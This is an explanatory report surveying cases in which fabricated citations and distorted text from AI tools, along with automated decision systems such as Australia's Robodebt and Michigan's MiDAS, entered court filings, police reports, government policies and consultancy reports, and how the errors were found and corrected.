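
### Two cases at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to bring most serious criminal charges in England and Wales. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a boy challenged its decision to continue prosecuting him for allegedly raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. A senior Crown prosecutor had reviewed the case at the request of the boy's solicitors and decided on 21 April 2026 that it should go ahead. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 authority called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

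The CPS did not disclose that record until 7 October, less than two weeks before the High Court hearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The boy's lawyers then discovered that *R v J* did not exist. For more than five months, only people inside the CPS could have caught the error. In a lawsuit, each side normally receives the other's briefs soon after they are filed, which is how Avianca's lawyers and Fivehouse could object so quickly.

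The prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions for which she had cited *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. If they were right, she had replaced a fabricated citation with a real case that she misrepresented. The corrected brief in *Leiske* had a similar problem, because it replaced misquotations with misrepresented holdings.

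According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the judges on 29 October called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but gave a "firm answer" of no when they asked whether the point affected the outcome. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any principle in the written record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. She conceded that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the rest of the challenge.

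That is a reasonable test of whether a decision was lawful, and quashing a sound decision over a bad reference would not obviously have helped anyone. But the test does little to protect the next defendant. The judges did not explain how the citation got into the record or say that they would act on it.

They did not mention AI either. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of its report, the Guardian understood that the details came from an AI summary produced during an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet". AI is therefore the likely source, but no court has found this. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have realised she was using an AI tool. The CPS said that its strict AI policy keeps AI out of legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. A prosecutor could break such a policy without noticing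 if a search engine puts AI-generated text above the ordinary results.

It was the second such case at the CPS that year. In July, Mr Justice Sweeting had recorded that the CPS relied on two "non-existent" authorities when opposing two people's appeals against extradition to Romania. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the authorities first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition, and that a junior barrister carried them over into another document. They were already before the court at the permission stage, when a judge decides whether an appeal can proceed, but nobody noticed them.

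Junior counsel then questioned the citations internally, shortly before the appellants raised the same problem, according to Legal Futures. This is one of the few examples here in which the author's own side spotted the error, although only after the court had received it twice. The Law Gazette reports that the barristers did not use the two cases in their skeleton argument, the written outline for the hearing. Sweeting dismissed the appeals and said that the false cases had made no difference. Legal news sites called the cases AI hallucinations, while the Guardian described AI as the likely cause.

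Senior managers at the CPS reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. Like Butler Snow's search of its old filings, the review covered work that nobody had challenged. It suggests that the lawyer's mistake was isolated, but it can't show whether colleagues had made the same one. The CPS also reminded its extradition lawyers of their duty to be accurate and circulated the lessons more widely. The CPS had admitted the errors in a letter dated 3 March 2026, seven weeks before the prosecutor in *LYC* cited *R v J*. It is unclear whether the lessons had reached her by then.

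### A victim's statement written by Copilot

In England, a victim personal statement tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, a police officer produced one by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reproduces the officer's instructions. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", quoted the sentencing guideline, and told Copilot to write the statement so that the offence met the higher harm category. The officer's stated goal was to get the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

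Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison. The prosecution had relied on the statement at his sentencing hearing. He complained about the statement's origin when he asked for permission to appeal.

The sentencing judge had apparently recognised the statement as rhetoric before anyone raised the use of AI on appeal. He relied on it for only two facts, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that she had said both things in her interview. It held in September 2026 that the statement had not lengthened the sentence and rejected this part of the appeal.

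The appeal judges nevertheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable". They said the police must never produce a witness statement this way, and nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. Those other cases may matter more than Gibson's, because another judge might not have noticed the style.

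Copilot had the interview to work from, so this failure differed from an invented citation. Someone who compared the statement with the transcript might have found every fact in it, but the officer had distorted the emphasis and wording. A victim's own account matters partly because it is in her words. The barristers Dolan and Hill point out that police officers may properly write statements for witnesses. The contents must accurately reflect the witness's own, uninfluenced evidence, and the witness must read the statement, or hear it read, and adopt it as true. In their view, the officer had corrupted the evidence and happened to use AI to do it.

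That seems right, but the tool left unusually good evidence. An officer who exaggerated a statement by hand would probably not have written down the intention to do so. The instructions, like Schwartz's chat history in *Mata*, show what the author wanted before anybody objected, so the use of AI is much better established here than in *LYC*.

### Why an invented authority does more harm in a court order

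A brief is a request to a judge, so if it cites an invented case, the opponent can respond and the judge can still reject the argument for other reasons. Once a court order takes effect, the parties generally have to obey it, even while they try to get it changed. If the order contains such an error, the losing party must find it and pay for an appeal or another application, often within a short time limit.

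Orders also stay in use longer than briefs because lawyers in other cases can cite them. Those lawyers have less reason to check the authorities in an order, since a court has apparently already done so. An invented case can also become harder to detect once an order cites it, because a search for its name may lead to a genuine judgment that discusses it, which a hurried reader could take as confirmation.

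An American trial court's decision does not bind other courts, which limits the damage a false citation can do. If the order also cites real cases for the same rule, removing the false one may change nothing. Still, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina warned in Renfer's case that a ruling based on fabricated authority can deny the losing party due process. The court added that some judges lack the time to verify every citation and that many clients cannot pay a lawyer to do it.

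Two federal trial judges issued orders of this kind within three weeks of each other in 2025. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the results of real cases and quoted passages that do not appear in them. Before anyone corrected it, the plaintiffs in another shareholder lawsuit cited it in the same court to support their own claim. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day.

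On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to statements by people who had given no evidence. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it. Wingate replaced the order and described the faults as clerical, the same word Renfer later used.

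Neither judge publicly explained the errors until Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them that October. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against chambers policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. In both cases, according to the judges, a draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual review, which included checking the citations. That review might well have caught the errors, but nothing in either chambers prevented staff from publishing a draft without it.

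The two judges' letters to Grassley confirm that AI was involved, which the faults in the orders could only suggest. They are weaker evidence of how it happened, because the judges had the most reason to describe the episodes as lapses by their staff. Castel could put Schwartz and LoDuca under oath and compare their accounts, and Numbers could question Renfer about each quotation, but the litigants in New Jersey and Mississippi had no comparable power over the judges.

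### When a judge signs what a lawyer wrote

Judges in many American courts ask the winning lawyer to draft the order, which saves time but lets an invented case pass straight from one side's argument into the ruling. This seems to have happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case that reached the Georgia Court of Appeals in 2025. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The appeals court thought the husband's lawyer had probably drafted the order.

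Shahid pointed out the false cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not address the problem and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeals judges suspected generative AI from the pattern of errors, but the lawyer had not admitted using it. They cancelled the trial court's order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

The trial judge was supposed to check the lawyer's work independently but signed the draft without looking up the cases, so nobody had verified it. Shahid then had to appeal to correct an error that a search might have exposed in a few minutes. A litigant who could not afford an appeal, or who assumed that a judge's citations must be real, would have been left with the original order.

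The Georgia court did not make Shahid prove that she would have won without the two invented cases. Courts in India have disagreed about whether it should matter that the result might have been the same without fake cases. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh relied on four non-existent judgments in a property dispute, and reported using an AI tool for the first time and believing the citations were genuine. The state's High Court left the order in place because it considered the underlying law correct, an approach similar to the one in *LYC*. In February 2026 two judges of the Supreme Court of India took a much stricter view, saying that a decision based on fake judgments was misconduct and not merely an error in decision-making.

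One practical argument for the High Court's approach is that reopening every order with a false citation would delay cases in which the result was never in doubt, and the winning party may have done nothing wrong. But somebody then has to decide what the result would have been with accurate sources. If the same judge decides, he or she has an interest in finding that the mistake made no difference. An appeal court is better placed to do it, provided that the loser can afford to appeal.

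## Official reviews and corrections: language-model errors in government decisions and reports

When a government document contains invented material, the body that issued it is often the first to say whether the result would have been the same without that material. It has an interest in saying yes, as a trial judge does when reviewing his own order. A court, a police inspectorate and a privacy regulator examined the three decisions below that affected particular people. Most of the evidence on policy reports comes from journalists, academics and the issuers, so showing that a reference was false is easier than showing how it got there.

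### A tax assessment and three missing rulings

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of ₹3.09 crore for the 2023-24 assessment year (a crore is ten million). On 27 March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, where officers assess returns without meeting the taxpayer, raised the figure to ₹27.91 crore. To reach that figure, the officer rejected ₹2.16 crore of purchases from one supplier and counted ₹22.66 crore of loans from the company's directors as income, according to the Bombay High Court's judgment, which *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces.

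For the loans, the officer took the highest balance of the year, including money the company already owed when the year began. He cited three court decisions to justify that step, but none of them exists. According to the company's lawyer, several High Courts, including Bombay's own, had held that the opening balance can't be added. This addition accounted for most of the increase, and if the lawyer was right, the invented rulings supported the opposite of the actual law.

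The officer also rejected the purchases, mainly on the ground that the supplier had not answered an official notice. The notice, dated 4 March, demanded a reply by the next day. The supplier replied on 8 March, 19 days before the assessment, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. An official who didn't look at the file could have made that mistake without using a language model.

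KMG Wires appealed within the tax system to avoid missing the deadline and also went to the High Court. The department apologised for overlooking the supplier's reply. On 22 September, almost six months after the assessment, it issued an order correcting the references to rulings it could not find. The department's lawyer still maintained that the addition was right.

On 6 October the judges cancelled the assessment, the tax demand and a notice proposing a penalty. They gave several reasons besides the false rulings, including the ignored evidence and the officer's failure to show the company how he had calculated the loan balance or to let it object. They did not decide whether either addition was correct.

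The court did not establish that AI was involved. It warned officials against blindly relying on AI results and described the false rulings as the kind of mistake that follows, but it also said that the officer still had to show where he had found them. A news agency report in ThePrint called the rulings AI-generated, which is probably true but goes further than the court did.

The judges ordered a new assessment by 31 December 2025. This time the officer had to hold a personal hearing and give the company at least seven days' notice of any judgments he meant to use. The notice would let the company look up the cases before the decision took effect, much as an opponent can in court, but this helps only taxpayers who can find and read case law. The Delhi High Court instead put the duty on officials, citing KMG Wires in *M/s J M Jain v Union of India* and saying that tax departments should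 verify every judgment before they issue a notice or finalise an assessment.

### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, where the council, police and other bodies discuss event safety, advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for the match in Birmingham on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, citing disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

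After heavy public criticism, the group agreed to reconsider the matter on 24 October and asked the police to put their reasons in writing. In the resulting report, the police stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. According to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), an interviewee from the force told inspectors that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who reports on how well police forces work.

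The force took almost three months to admit this publicly. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and had traced the error to a Google search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that nobody had used AI tools for the report. On 12 January he wrote to the committee that the source was Copilot. Sky Sports reported that the letter corrected his assistant chief constable's evidence as well as his own.

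The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that Guildford did not mislead MPs on purpose. Staff had disclosed to others in the force by 6 January that Copilot had been used, but nobody had told him. The committee still accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier and he had not examined the evidence himself. Renfer's superiors at the US attorney's office also relied on what subordinates told them, but Guildford repeated the wrong account to Parliament and presented it as the result of an investigation.

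The match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report of 24 October.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed | Dutch commanders said 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact |
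| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver; damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
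| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group gave its advice eight days before it received the report. It mattered to the second decision, which the group's chair had described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Even then, a past fixture against West Ham gave little indication of how dangerous the visiting fans were, and the claims about Amsterdam were much more relevant.

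Some of those claims may also have come from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had produced some of the key statements about Amsterdam, but it doesn't identify which ones. The committee also says that a letter from the operation's commander on 10 October, six days before the ban, included material from an AI search. At least one error seems to have had a human source, because Guildford described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption".

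Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. The table supports him. Apart from the West Ham match, every error made the disorder look larger or the Maccabi fans look worse. At the canal, for example, the victim was a visiting fan, but the police report described a group of visiting fans as the attackers. Random mistakes by a search tool would not favour one side so consistently. Officers could have introduced the slant through the questions they asked Copilot or the answers they kept, but without the prompts it is impossible to say which.

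The force had an intelligence unit that could have tested the claims, but some of the material in the report had bypassed it, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group then accepted what the police told it. Its members relied on a specialist, as Haringey Law Centre had relied on its barrister, but the events in Amsterdam were on the public record, and the committee thought the group should have asked harder questions. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, even though in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

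The Dutch police could have corrected most of the list. The Sunday Times asked them about it and reported on 23 November, after Aston Villa had played the match without visiting supporters, that they did not recognise parts of the account.

Cooke accepted that the police had correctly identified the match as high-risk, and the force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were planning to arm themselves against Maccabi fans. But the evidence that the police gave the group concentrated on the danger posed by the fans themselves. An accurate report might have led to the same ban, or to heavier protection for the visitors. Cooke found that the police had argued so forcefully that the group had "little or no option" but to agree.

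Guildford retired in January 2026. Jacques's (2026) *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* reported him as saying that a "political and media frenzy" around his position was harming the force. Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reported the payment he received. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The watchdog also says the 24 October report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but on Cooke's timeline this can be true only of the reconsideration.

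### A child protection report that contradicted itself

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT for a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences against someone else. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll as a strength of the parents' care because they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

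*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), gives the fullest account of the case. OVIC enforces the state's privacy law, which requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate.

The false material was a judgement about the facts, so there was no citation to look up, but anyone who read both passages closely could have seen the contradiction. The worker claimed to have checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where necessary, and the team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after the department submitted it, one of its lawyers read the report on the day of another hearing and noticed strange language and an inadequate assessment of the risk. The department withdrew the report and gave the court a new one.

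The lawyer had several clues besides the doll: needlessly elaborate sentences, others that made no sense, and some American spelling. The style of an AI-written statement also seems to have made the judge who sentenced Jerome Gibson suspicious. Relying on style is an unreliable safeguard, because a newer model, or an author who asks for plain Australian English, could produce the same bad reasoning without the odd phrasing.

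OVIC found that the faulty report had not changed any decision by the department or the court. The court had already made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. OVIC still classed the breach as serious because the text understated the danger to the child, which the report was meant to describe.

The department searched a year of files from the worker's unit for other cases and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 of its employees, about 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. Neither figure is a count of errors. Some of the signs were features of style that can also appear in writing done without ChatGPT, and the browsing logs did not record what anyone typed.

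That gap in the records also affected the main finding on privacy. The worker denied entering names or other identifying details into ChatGPT, then resigned, which limited the department's inquiries. OVIC decided on the balance of probabilities that the denial was untrue, because colleagues recalled the worker entering clients' names while showing them how to use the tool, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put it back afterwards. Although those colleagues had seen the practice, the department investigated because of the lawyer's reading of the report.

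At the time, the department had no rules on generative AI and no technical limits on access to it. OVIC ordered it to ban child protection staff from using such tools and to block a list of them until 5 November 2026. The department accepted that it had breached the privacy principles, but claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC pointed out that it had found staff doing this.

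### South Africa's draft AI policy

A national policy has many more readers than the few who must act on a report to a children's court, but few of the policy's readers need to open any particular source. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. At least six of its 67 references were fabricated, according to the technology news site TechCentral. The news outlet News24 exposed them on 25 April. Its journalists found that several researchers credited in the list had never written on the topics attributed to them.

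Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft the next day. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). According to TechCentral, he thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. The formal withdrawal appeared in the government gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb, another technology news site.

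The false references stayed in the document through drafting in the department, the minister's own review and a cabinet decision. Malatsi later insisted that he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft (quoted in Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The headline of Whitehead (2026) reads *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Both statements can be true, because a minister can argue at length about what a policy should do without checking its references, especially if he assumes that the officials who compiled them had read the sources.

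Producing the replacement is taking much longer than finding the false references did. Malatsi appointed an independent panel of researchers and lawyers, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to ensure the new version is based on good evidence. In May the department told a parliamentary committee about its internal investigation and aimed to invite public comments in January 2027, ITWeb reported. The committee was not satisfied with the explanation. By September Malatsi was promising a draft for the cabinet by the end of March 2027. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that officials told MPs in November that they had no mandate to brief them on the new text.

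The fake references, about 9% of the total, delayed the government by most of a year. Malatsi could have deleted them and kept the text open for comment, and some of that time would then have gone into consulting the public on proposals that may have been sensible. But there may have been more fakes than the six known ones. He could not have vouched for the analysis until somebody had checked what the other 61 sources said.

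### Two reports by Deloitte

Other governments had this problem before South Africa. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors in official or semi-official documents. Some governments had paid consultants for the faulty text.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps enforce conditions on welfare payments. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly written by one of his colleagues but outside her field. The book did not exist, and he also found other invented academic works and a made-up quotation from a real court judgment, with the judge's name misspelled. The Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August.

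A revised version appeared at the start of October, about three months after the original. Its reference list had 127 entries, down from 141, and the quotation from the judge was gone. Deloitte also disclosed in this version, for the first time, that it had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in part of the work. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

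Rudge did not find this reassuring. He pointed out that in some places several real sources had replaced one invented source, which suggested to him that the original statement had never been based on any particular evidence. Even if Deloitte's consultants knew the literature and had only documented it badly, a reader of the first version could not tell whether a footnoted statement came from expert knowledge or was a guess. The report was also advising a government on whether its system complied with the law, so the invented quotation from a judge was false legal advice.

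Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid almost C$1.6 million for it. The plan was more than 500 pages long and came out in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent, a local news site, reported that at least four of its citations were false. A researcher named as an author of one cited paper said that it did not exist and that she had never worked with some of her supposed co-authors.

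Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and would correct a small number of citations, which it said did not affect the findings. It denied that AI had written the report but said staff had used AI selectively to support some of the research citations. If the consultants wrote a claim and then asked a language model for a source to support it, they made the kind of request that sharply raised fabrication in Naboulsi's experiments. That sequence would also explain how the firm could sincerely believe its conclusions were unaffected, since they came before the citations.

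### The "Make America Healthy Again" report and ENISA

On 22 May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. It had more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as the author of a paper on anxiety in teenagers, said she had not written it. NOTUS also found that the report misstated the conclusions of some real studies.

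The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the substance of the report. The health department also called the errors minor. The administration replaced the missing sources within a day, but NOTUS then found further problems in the corrected version. The government never properly explained how the false references got in. The Washington Post noticed that some web addresses in the notes contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to sources. The marker is good evidence that somebody used such a tool to find references, but it doesn't show who wrote the text.

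A report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a milder form of the same problem, with faults in 26 of its 492 footnotes, or about 5%. A footnote can be faulty because a web page has moved or an author mistyped the address, or because the source was invented. Readers cannot follow the footnote to its source in any of these cases, but only an invented source casts doubt on how the authors arrived at the claim.

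### Why the errors last, and whether the conclusions survive

Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to find the false cases in *Mata*, and the defendants in *Leiske* took five days. When a government publishes a policy, nobody is paid to look for such errors. Its opponents generally argue about what it proposes, and showing that one footnote is false will rarely defeat it.

Not all the policy cases fit the idea that such errors last longer, however. Journalists exposed the American report in seven days and the South African draft in 15, about as fast as an opponent in court. Both documents were politically prominent, and hallucinated references in a policy on AI were especially newsworthy. False citations in the health workforce plan for a Canadian province of roughly half a million people remained for six months. How quickly errors are found seems to depend on how much attention a document attracts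 and whether a reader happens to know the field, as Rudge did. Errors may remain indefinitely in reports that nobody writes about, and the known cases cannot show how many such reports there are.

The other reason is that many officials don't treat references as something to verify. In a policy report, unlike a legal brief, a long bibliography often serves mainly to show that the writers did some research. Reviewers who see it that way will check that the list looks complete, and language models are very good at producing lists that do.

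This also complicates the defence that the conclusions did not depend on the false sources. Deloitte, its Australian client and the US administration all used some form of it, and they may well be right about many individual claims. A province can need more nurses even if the study cited to show it doesn't exist. But if the authors can remove a source without changing the argument, they did not base the argument on it, and they should still tell readers what they did base it on. Adding a genuine study afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because someone who searches only for support will usually find some.

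A more convincing correction would list each deleted source next to the claim it had supported, along with any support the claim still has, so that readers could see which claims had lost their only support. The Indian tax department took a simpler approach in the KMG Wires case. It corrected the references to the three rulings and defended the addition they had supported, but the judges made it start the assessment again.

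## Public inquiries into automated decisions made in bulk

The four systems below matched records, applied fixed rules or scored people for risk. None was a language model, but they are included because public inquiries documented in detail how governments removed human checks and how officials ignored those that remained. Many of the accounts of language-model errors so far depend on what a lawyer or official chose to disclose. Inquiries with legal powers could make governments hand over internal emails and legal advice, and could question the officials who wrote them. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses.

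### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services looked for people it had supposedly overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department took annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. This method was known as income averaging.

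A simplified example shows the flaw in averaging. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit. She correctly declares no earnings for those fortnights and receives the full benefit. Her income for the year is A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$800 reduces it by 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$350. Averaging therefore makes it look as if she was overpaid A$350 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, and creates a debt of 350 × 13 = A$4,550 that she does not owe.

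The calculation would be right for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight. It goes wrong when earnings are uneven, as they are for the many people who claim benefits because their work has stopped. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, adds that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging would make a student who worked all summer and studied all autumn look like someone with a steady part-time job.

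According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, the department responded to a discrepancy by writing to the person instead of having an official investigate. The person then had to disprove the debt or pay it. Disproving it could mean finding payslips from a job several years earlier. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that by late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that debts based on incorrect data "were issued with no review".

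Robodebt had therefore removed two of the five checks described at the start, the author and the supervisor. The recipient had to do the checking, after the department had concluded that she probably owed money.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

In 2014, before the scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, expressed concern that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her concern but felt under time pressure to push the proposal forward, according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Government lawyers also advised that year that income averaging would not be legal.

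That advice should have stopped the proposal or sent it to Parliament for a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined how the proposal reached the cabinet in 2015. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind the payments, so it was the department best placed to object.

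Some recipients of the notices challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The Royal Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The cases would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier. Neither did, so other recipients never learned why the successful claimants had escaped their debts.

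An appeal is the last of the five checks, and in these cases the tribunal got the law right. But a ruling on one person's debt did not change the rule that had produced it. Somebody in the department had to read the decision and recognise that it applied to everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had read neither a key tribunal ruling nor the 2014 legal advice. She told the inquiry that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a fair point about volume, but it doesn't explain why a ruling against the legal basis of the whole scheme was handled like any other. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a system for identifying such decisions and bringing them to senior officials, and another for publishing them.

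The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated Robodebt in early 2017, which gave an outsider a chance to examine the rule itself. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. When an outside reviewer depends on the department for information, one dishonest answer can keep the reviewer from finding the central problem.

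In September 2017, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging, although colleagues had advised against the method three years earlier and others were already questioning its lawfulness. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports the Royal Commission's criticism of this request. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz similarly asked ChatGPT for cases "in support", but unlike him, the government's lawyers already had contrary advice on file.

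A Federal Court case ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts and conceded that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. In 2020 it began refunding the debts people had paid and cancelling the rest.

### The number of victims, the settlements and the integrity findings

Accounts of Robodebt give different totals, partly because they count different things. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, a larger figure because many debts had not yet been paid. The government refers to more than 500,000 victims in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt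 Scheme*, but doesn't explain the count. Several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts.

The New Daily valued the 2020 class-action settlement at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was additional compensation. The Royal Commission then published evidence of what officials had known, which gave the victims grounds to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

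Findings against individuals took longer still. A taskforce at the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) ran separate inquiries under the public service code of conduct, and in September 2024 the commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached it. The NACC examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred in a sealed chapter. Its report, published on 11 March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but none by the other four. The four included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the sealed chapter is now public and that the investigations it recommended are complete.

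The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions it had obtained were not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Inquiries that can compel people to answer often get more information than a criminal court could, but the answers may not be usable to punish anyone. The corruption the NACC found also does not explain most of the failure. Two officials deceived their colleagues or an investigator, while many others left rulings unread, accepted assurances or kept to a deadline.

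### MiDAS: fraud findings without an official

Besides raising debts, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In many cases the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), also determined automatically that they were guilty. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two databases cannot establish.

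When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped using when the benefit ended. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, so a disputed $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 or more. It collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

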